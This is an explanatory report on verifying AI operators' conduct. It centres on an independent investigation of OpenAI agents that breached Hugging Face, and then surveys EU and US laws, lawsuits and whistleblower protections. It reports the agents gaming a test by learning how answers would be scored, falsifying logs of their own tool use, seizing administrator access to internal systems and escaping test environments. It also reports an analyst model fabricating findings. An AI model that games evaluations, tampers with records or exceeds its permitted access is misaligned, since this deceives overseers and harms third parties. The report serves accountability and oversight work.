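OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice, and they spent six days on site between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to request each dataset. The Indian Express reports that they could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices.

By the end, the researchers had two main sources. One was a copy of 1.2 million entries from the main message board, which amounted to just over 70,000 messages and files because agents had split files into many fragments. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers saw no sign that they weren't.

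The researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work in public, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the text.

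The extra visits changed those conclusions. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team learned only on its last day in the offices how the agents had organised themselves. If the team had stopped after the planned two days, its report would have left this out.

### Testing whether the records were complete

On the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how many relevant transcripts were missing, they compared the ones they had with the message board. If none of the transcripts showed an agent writing a particular message on the board, some of the evidence was missing.

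They picked 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only three of those 15 to an agent in the set, and OpenAI later traced six. Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate but enough to show that the set was missing a lot. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for authors the search had missed, the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

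OpenAI had earlier declined to assemble a fuller set because of the time it would take. After this result, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had, by searching for every ExploitGym agent that had used the board that week. The researchers then tested the combined set with 100 new messages, again chosen at random:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
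| Found the probable agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found no author | 1 |

They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity that week. They estimated that the transcripts recorded a smaller share, a little over 90%, because many had gaps or ended early.

As with sampled replies, a random sample with no problems leaves some uncertainty. If 3% of messages had no author in the transcripts, 100 random checks would all succeed about 5% of the time. If 100 checks find no misses, the miss rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of checks gives the approximate limit.

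The actual test was not perfect, so the limits are wider. One message could not be traced to an author, and the true rate of such failures could be as high as about 4.7%. Seven messages had no matching action, and that rate could be as high as about 13%. The researchers' figures are reasonable best estimates, but the transcripts could be somewhat less complete than estimated. The tracing was also done by an AI agent that was told to keep trying if it failed, and it may have credited a few messages to the wrong author.

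A sample of the supplied data cannot reveal data that the operator left out. Suppose an operator withheld the transcripts of five of the 1,200 agents, and each of the five wrote an average number of messages. A random sample of 100 messages would have about a 34% chance of including at least one from those five agents. If the operator also removed their messages from the board, the chance would be zero for a sample of any size.

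There is no evidence that OpenAI withheld records, and doing so would have been odd given that it kept handing over more, but the test could not have ruled it out. OpenAI estimated that the copied board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through the service hosting it. The researchers thought this plausible but did not check it carefully. They also found that some agents had communicated through other companies' services, although probably not much.

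### Rebuilding the order of events

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not recover in the time available. Without those timestamps, the researchers could not tell which of two agents had acted first, or whether an agent had read a message before doing what the message suggested.

They worked around the problem by finding moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example by checking a computer's clock. They then estimated the times of the actions in between by spacing them evenly. To test the method, they hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. In about 139,000 tests, half the estimates were within 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

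Those figures slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the method works best inside a cluster. As a further check, OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. That is precise enough for a day-by-day account, but not to show, for example, that a particular agent acted before an employee could have stopped it. The researchers would not have needed to estimate times with a log that recorded the time of every action.

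### AI agents as analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three researchers to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The researchers ran 12 searches across the whole set, each for one kind of behaviour, and then checked some of the results by hand. The agents wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis, and the researchers did not have time to review much of the output from three of the searches.

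The agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous", meaning it tended to accept the reasoning of the agents it was studying. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive.

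GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of it, and nearly all the rest were copies of an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they say they might not have noticed if it had.

They believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI. Both points seem right. An investigator could measure how much the AI misses by reading a random sample of transcripts in full. If people find 40 relevant events in the sample and the AI finds 30 of them, the AI catches about 75%. If it reports 300 events in the whole set, and all of them are genuine, the true number is probably nearer 400.

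A second model from another developer would be less likely to make the same mistakes. The operator may not want to send its secrets to a rival, but it could run a model with published weights on its own computers.

In this incident, the agents acted as dishonest insiders by falsifying some records of their own tool use. About 7% of the transcripts contained such falsifications, all small in scale as far as the researchers could tell. By contrast, OpenAI's report states that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but readers cannot tell from the reports. The researchers had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not comment on the difference.

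### What Hugging Face's records added

Hugging Face's records helped OpenAI discover that it was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with an intrusion into its systems, and had also come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the developer Simon Willison calls this discovery his favourite detail of the affair.

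Hugging Face published its technical account in late July, four weeks before OpenAI did. Its analysts counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found this account noticeably more technical than OpenAI's, with lines of code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's records are the best check on when the attack on it began and ended, because OpenAI's administrators had no control over them. Both these records and the transcripts show that the agents lost access on 13 July.

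A victim's records show what an intruder did but are much weaker evidence of why. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026), but he had to infer that from its actions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents had already worked out the answers to the test and mainly wanted to learn how it would score them, so that they could pass off answers obtained by cheating as legitimate. Early reports had said the agents were stealing the answers, and OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack largely in those terms.

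This is the clearest case of the independent investigation changing the account of what happened. The evidence is still only the models' own written reasoning. But that reasoning came from hundreds of agents, and they had little reason to stage it because they seemed to assume that nobody scoring the test would read it.

### The dispute over who set the terms

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI dictated the terms of the investigation and limited its scope. (The article includes a disclosure that *The New York Times* has sued OpenAI over copyright.) Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, said the outsiders had covered only a small part of what happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably reveals more about the incident's severity and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. Redwood was one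 of the two organisations that took part, so his criticism is hard to attribute to rivalry or ignorance of the work.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues that trade secrets don't justify such limits. She says that if outsiders can inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property, they can inspect AI companies.

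The researchers were more positive, calling the exercise an "excellent precedent". They wrote that it is very valuable to bring in outsiders early, while a company is still working out what happened, and that OpenAI had been forthcoming. OpenAI's spokesperson also called it an important precedent and said the company would use what it had learned to better support future investigations.

But METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and the researchers knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They say this influenced their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Without the legal powers of an official investigation, they could only accept OpenAI's terms, negotiate or stay away.

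OpenAI deserves credit for supplying more data when the researchers showed that the earlier set was inadequate. However, the next company to have an incident could cite this case as a precedent for choosing the questions, dates and redactions itself. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did from 7 to 13 July, but it provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI's managers acted responsibly.

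### METR's proposal for a full investigation

METR had published a more ambitious plan the day before the researchers and OpenAI agreed on terms. METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had documented 44 such incidents across four major companies in May.

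| | METR's proposal | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site |
| Models | Investigators run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Records | Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with some gaps |
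| Staff | Interviews | Interviews with nine researchers |
| Training | Searches of the training data for similar behaviour, and possibly experiments that leave out parts of the data | Excluded |
| Repairs | An assessment of whether they address the causes | Excluded |

METR accepts that a narrower first investigation can establish basic facts sooner, and that is what happened here. A second stage would need the research model, which OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Restricting access to a model that has broken into another company is sensible, but it also prevents anyone from testing whether the model would do it again. A supervised experiment on an isolated computer might be a reasonable compromise.

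For now, only OpenAI has given an account of the causes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex forms of cheating increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. This admission is fairly credible because it reflects badly on the company. OpenAI's technical report also makes more reassuring claims, such as that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The researchers could not check that claim, and a customer should treat it as a self-audit. METR's later work as an embedded evaluator covers training, but only within one run.

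### A procedure for the next incident

An investigator can follow the same five steps for a much smaller incident. Suppose the savings assistant has opened accounts that customers say they never requested.

1. Preserve the records before repairing anything. When OpenAI rebuilt its internal service in early July, it wiped the agents' first message board from the live system, although it had kept a copy of the old storage. It copied the later board only on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to alter it. The savings operator should copy its logs, prompts, settings and staff messages at once, and send a hash of the copy to its audit firm the same day. It should also keep the model version that was running.

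2. Fix the scope in writing. The period should start well before the first known warning and end after the last repair, and the questions should cover what staff knew and decided as well as what the system did. The document should state who asked for each exclusion and why, and how the investigator can request more.

3. Test completeness with a sample that the operator did not choose. An investigator can pick 300 accounts at random from the partner bank's list and look for each one in the assistant's log. Because the list comes from the bank, this test can reveal entries that the operator never supplied. The investigator should repeat it whenever the operator hands over a new set of records.

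4. Seek other outside records early, such as customers' receipts and suppliers' usage data, and ask for them directly. Some suppliers delete their records after a few weeks.

5. Publish what nobody could check. The report should list the excluded questions, the refused requests, the estimated share of missing records and any analysis that rests on AI. It should also include the exact prompt, or explain its absence. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report omits the prompt its agents received, and Wijk and colleagues only summarise it, so readers cannot judge for themselves how clearly OpenAI had told the agents what not to do.

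## Using legal powers and employees' reports

An assessor under contract sees only what the operator has agreed to show. Governments can sometimes demand evidence without the operator's consent, and employees can reveal things that outsiders might not think to ask about.

How useful a law is for verification depends on who can demand evidence under it, what they can demand, from which companies and from what date, and whether the operator can refuse. It also depends on whether the operator must admit an auditor or only publish or report information. An operator that only has to publish or report writes the document itself, so it is auditing itself, though under threat of a legal penalty. An auditor with a legal right of access can check that document against the operator's records.

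### Logging duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets logging duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay loans. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and substantial modifications. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for businesses that use the system. National authorities can demand a provider's logs under Article 21.

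These duties would help an investigator, but they fall well short of the records an auditor needs. None of these articles requires a tamper-evident log or an outside custodian, or specifies whether a one-hour change to a system prompt counts as a substantial modification. An auditor who visits once a year might find only the last six months of logs. The savings assistant is probably not high-risk, because it recommends accounts and does not decide who gets credit.

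The duties do not apply yet, either. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, an auditor who wants these logs must rely on a contract or another law.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had stronger powers over companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 91, it can require a supplier to produce documents and answer questions. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access through an API or to the source code. A company that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide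 yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission sent its first requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered model security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Such requests come before any formal inquiry, as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) explains.

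On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' escapes from test environments, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were responsible and which incidents had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that AI companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If she is right, the companies' answers would leave out some incidents even if they reported everything they knew.

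The companies may also dispute what the Act covers. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, which would exclude many internal systems. A Commission official replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading will lead to legal disputes. On the official's reading, the Commission could use its powers on a model in testing only after the model had escaped and affected the EU market.

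OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's code of practice, which suppliers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for safeguards against insiders, such as background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights. Like the companies' own policies, these measures deal mainly with theft. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models. A company can skip this evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The company chooses the evaluator, so the questions about contract terms still apply.

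### State laws on publishing and reporting

Three US states have passed laws on the most advanced models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The laws follow a common template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois's strictest duties apply to developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They would not apply to the savings operator, which runs a product on someone else's model.

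Under all three laws, large developers must publish a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. California allows 15 days for an ordinary incident report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. These duties give outsiders written claims to test but do not give anyone access to the logs. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this self-reporting with the independent verification Illinois has added.

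The incidents that developers must report are also narrowly defined. According to the law's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion of damage from one incident
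- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and there is no sign that it did $1 billion of damage. It would count only under the last item, and a company's lawyers could dispute each of its conditions. A developer could therefore reasonably decide that it did not have to report a similar incident.

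### The Illinois audit

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it is complying with the law's main section, including whether it is following its own published safety document. Illinois is the first US state to require this, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Most of the law takes effect a year earlier, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes, so throughout 2027 developers will report incidents and publish model reports with no auditor checking them.

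The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Neither company can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material breaches and the evidence it reviewed.

These terms are better than those in many voluntary contracts, but the developer still chooses the auditor. The law also does not mention private interviews or searches of internal messages, so the auditor would have to argue that these are reasonably necessary. It does not define "financial interest" either, which would matter if a developer wanted to appoint a business partner, as Anthropic has done with Accenture.

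Developers can insist that the auditor work on their premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. That protects their secrets, but an auditor who cannot copy a log can check millions of entries only if the developer provides a suitable computer on site.

Illinois officials receive the audit report with the developer's redactions. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward. The law has no similar retention rule for the system's logs. An investigator in 2033 might therefore be able to read the auditor's conclusions from 2028 but find none of the records the auditor examined.

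The auditor also measures the developer against a document that the developer wrote. If the developer promised only "appropriate monitoring", the audit will be hard to fail. A customer should therefore read the document before relying on a clean report.

### California's optional verifiers

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405 (Ramos, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Under section 8898.4, SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier or undergo an audit in order to develop or run an AI system (enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), although Ramos's headline suggests that companies must now undergo audits.

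SB 813 requires a state agency to set standards, by 1 January 2028, for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. The agency must consider each applicant's expertise and independence and develop procedures for suspending organizations that mislead people. AB 1405 deals with registering AI auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) described the bill as concerning audits that another state law already required.

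*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 a landmark. The law could be useful because customers and courts would have a public list of auditors who had met a standard. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed the state's standards would be relevant evidence but would not settle the case. This gives companies some reason to volunteer for an audit, though less for those with more to hide.

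### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what it calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

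Each company can choose its outside auditor and decide what that auditor sees. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a government auditor or set a common test method. The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

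A director at one of the six companies can still use the accord to ask who the outside auditor is, when the committee last received a report and what the auditor was refused. An outsider can ask the same questions but has no right to an answer. A public commitment can also become evidence in a consumer-protection case if a company breaks it while telling customers that the company is complying.

### The federal inquiry and California's lawsuit

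Regulators can also use older laws that don't mention AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In mid-October, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. According to an Axios report cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the FTC wants documents on incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and plans to subpoena third parties later.

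The third-party subpoenas may be especially useful, because they can reach a cloud provider's bill or a victim's server log even if the operator wants to keep it private. The FTC's power does not depend on how much computing went into a model. If the savings operator had secretly stopped its assistant from mentioning fees, the FTC could investigate that as a deceptive practice. The process can be slow, because companies can contest a demand and the FTC has to go to court to enforce one. An inquiry is not by itself evidence of wrongdoing.

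California went further on 16 November, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. His office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

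OpenAI supplied some of the facts behind the suit. The company has accepted responsibility for the attack. The complaint says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that this is the company's own count, not a list of 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical internal systems. OpenAI's technical report supports this allegation for at least one internal service.

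The claims about OpenAI's knowledge and motives, including that it knew its safeguards were inadequate and that its culture put growth before safety, remain allegations, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports. Bonta in effect replied that nobody yet knows the full extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been transparent, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

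The lawsuit could help resolve that dispute, because each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Bonta's lawyers may be able to get the internal messages that OpenAI's four embedded assessors cannot read. But the public may not see them, because courts often seal trade secrets and a settlement could end the case before trial.

The state is seeking a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly matter to a company of that size. The total would be far larger if the court counted a violation for every consumer who received a misleading statement. The state is also asking for court-ordered changes and any profits from the alleged misconduct, which may matter more than the penalties.

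A public demand from officials carries less force than a subpoena. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces one such demand, made after the attack. OpenAI could refuse, although that might lead to a subpoena.

### Who can demand what

| Instrument | Who can demand evidence | What they can demand | From whom | Starting when | Can the operator refuse? |
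|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | National authorities | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Providers and business users of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No, if the logs exist and are under its control |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The Commission | Documents and answers, then access to the model | Suppliers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No, though it may dispute whether the Act applies |
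| California SB 53 | The state | Published safety documents, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Developers of the most advanced models | 1 January 2026 | No, but it writes the reports itself |
| New York RAISE Act | The state | Published safety documents and incident reports | Large developers | 1 January 2027 | No, but it writes the reports itself |
| Illinois SB 315 | The state; an auditor chosen by the developer | Incident reports for the state; necessary materials for the auditor | Reports from developers of the most advanced models; audits of the large ones | Reports in 2027, audits in 2028 | No, but it can redact the state's copy of the audit |
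| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody, under SB 813 | Nothing from an operator; SB 813 sets standards for verifiers | Volunteers | Standards due by 1 January 2028 | Yes |
| White House accord | Nobody | Whatever each company agrees to show its auditor | Six companies | 29 September 2026 | Yes |
| FTC inquiry | The FTC | Documents, written answers and testimony | AI companies and third parties | Demands sent in October 2026 | No, though it can challenge a demand |
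| California's suit | The attorney general, through the court | Documents and testimony relevant to the claims | OpenAI and other witnesses | November 2026 | No, though it can object to particular requests |

### When the records do not exist

A subpoena for the savings operator's March change log would produce the same edited file that misled the auditor. A lawyer could hand it over and swear in good faith that it was complete, because only the administrator knew about the missing entries. If the operator had never logged prompt changes, it could truthfully answer that it had no such records.

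Penalties for false statements make it riskier to lie about a record, but some are too small to deter a company. Suppose a company with yearly turnover of $50 billion could gain $20 million by hiding a failed test and releasing a model early. Illinois limits the penalty for a first violation to $1 million, so the company would profit even if it were certain to be caught. The maximum fine under the EU Act would be $1.5 billion, so about a 1.3% chance of being caught and fined that amount would cancel the expected gain. Real fines are often below the maximum, but damage to the company's reputation adds to its losses.

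These penalties can also discourage companies from keeping detailed logs, because investigators may find material in them that contradicts the company's public statements. Illinois also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a company with poor records may find that exemption easier to claim. Penalties for lying therefore work much better alongside a duty to record specific events.

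The duty to preserve evidence limits what a company can delete once it has reason to expect a lawsuit. Under Rule 37(e) of the US federal court rules, a court can act if a party loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against that party. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

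An administrator who erases two log entries before anyone complains may get away with it, but doing so after a preservation notice could lose the company its case and send the administrator to prison. That risk gives a colleague who receives the same instruction a strong personal reason to refuse.

Courts can also order a company to suspend routine deletion. In May 2025, the judge handling evidence in *The New York Times*' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT outputs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. The duty to keep new outputs ended that September. OpenAI had objected that the order broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. That objection was reasonable, and it is a good reason to keep such orders narrow. Someone investigating the savings assistant could request the full prompt, settings and administrator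 logs, but the text of conversations only from the relevant weeks.

An order should cover everything an investigator would copy after an incident. It should also name records people might overlook, such as earlier versions of the filters and tool permissions, logs of administrator access, and backups that the operator would otherwise overwrite. Even a broad order cannot obtain information that nobody recorded.

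### What employees can add

For those events, the best source may be someone who was there. An employee may have heard a manager tell the administrator to remove the fee instruction, or know that a safety review took ten minutes, even if no log or document records it. Employees can also tell investigators which records ought to exist, which helps because a request for "the backup of the prompt server from the night of 12 March" is much harder to evade than one for "all relevant documents". Daniel Berulis's account of the missing logs at the labour board, for example, gave investigators dates and account types to look for.

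An employee may also have misunderstood what they saw, or may be lying, as Nickolas Sharp was. Investigators should treat a report as a reason to secure particular records and look for a second source before accusing anyone.

Illinois bars developers from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true. Developers also cannot use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, update the reporter monthly, and share reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. Any officer or director accused in a report must be excluded from seeing it.

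The protection has four important limits:

1. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A platform engineer whose manager tells them to delete logs might not qualify, and the definition does not mention contractors. Other staff have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.
2. The protected recipients are the state, federal authorities, the employee's managers, and certain colleagues with power to investigate. The list does not include journalists, outside researchers or the auditor whom the same law requires. An employee who wants protection for telling the auditor about a missing log would have to look for it in another law.
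3. The subject must be a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Secretly removing an instruction about bank fees would probably be neither.
4. The law exempts employees' reports from public-records requests, but the exemption refers to reports made under section 30, while the whistleblower provisions are in section 20. This looks like a drafting error. Until someone corrects it, an employee cannot be sure that a report to the state will stay confidential.

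SB 53 protects a similarly defined group in California. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader because it applies to breaches of the AI Act and covers contractors and former staff.

Legal protection does not remove the fear of reporting. A company may find another reason to dismiss an employee who made a report, and a court may take years to decide whether that reason was genuine. Anonymous reporters can also be identified. If only three people knew that monitoring was off, a manager can guess who reported it. An administrator of the reporting system may also be able to see who logged in.

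Confidentiality agreements discourage employees from speaking out even where a law would override the agreements, because few want a legal dispute with their employer. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Outsiders could easily have mistaken former employees' silence for satisfaction. After the report, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's shares and would release former staff from these terms.

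Even modest fear of retaliation can greatly reduce the chance that anyone reports a concealed failure. Suppose eight people know about the failure, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 3%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 22%. In practice, the eight talk to one another and watch what happens to the first person who speaks, so one visible act of retaliation could silence all of them. A board that wants honest reports should therefore look closely at how managers treated the last person who reported a problem.

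### Cost, trade secrets and regulators' skills

The most common objection to compulsory audits, their cost, is weak for the companies Illinois covers. An audit at the second assurance level might cost about $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The larger burden is probably the time engineers spend explaining their systems, and overlapping audits for several states could multiply it. Illinois partly addresses this by accepting compliance with a designated federal rule that has equivalent reporting and audit requirements. The voluntary White House accord does not look like such a rule.

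The objection is much stronger for a small operator. If the savings company has revenue of $5 million, a $1 million audit would take a fifth of it. Requiring the company to keep basic logs and hand them over on request would cost far less and give an investigator most of what they need.

Companies also worry, with good reason, about trade secrets. Illinois protects these through on-site review, confidentiality terms, redactions and exemptions from public-records law. These measures probably deal with most of the risk, but they leave the state to judge an audit from a document the developer has edited. A better compromise would let a few cleared officials read the full report on the developer's premises, as the auditor reads the developer's records.

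The doubt about regulators' skills is harder to answer. Illinois has given the main role to its emergency management and homeland security agency, which does not specialise in AI. The agency can charge developers for the cost of administering the law, so it could hire experts, but AI companies can usually pay them more. The European Commission can draw on a scientific panel whose members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and can appoint outside experts for an evaluation.

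A regulator can do useful checks without matching the skill of a company's best engineers. It can compare an operator's answers with a cloud bill, notice that a log starts a week too late, or ask why two reports give different numbers. It does need enough skill to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. California's standards for verifiers could help other states with that, but they are due on 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit duty begins. The first auditors in Illinois may therefore have to start work before any state has approved a list of auditors.
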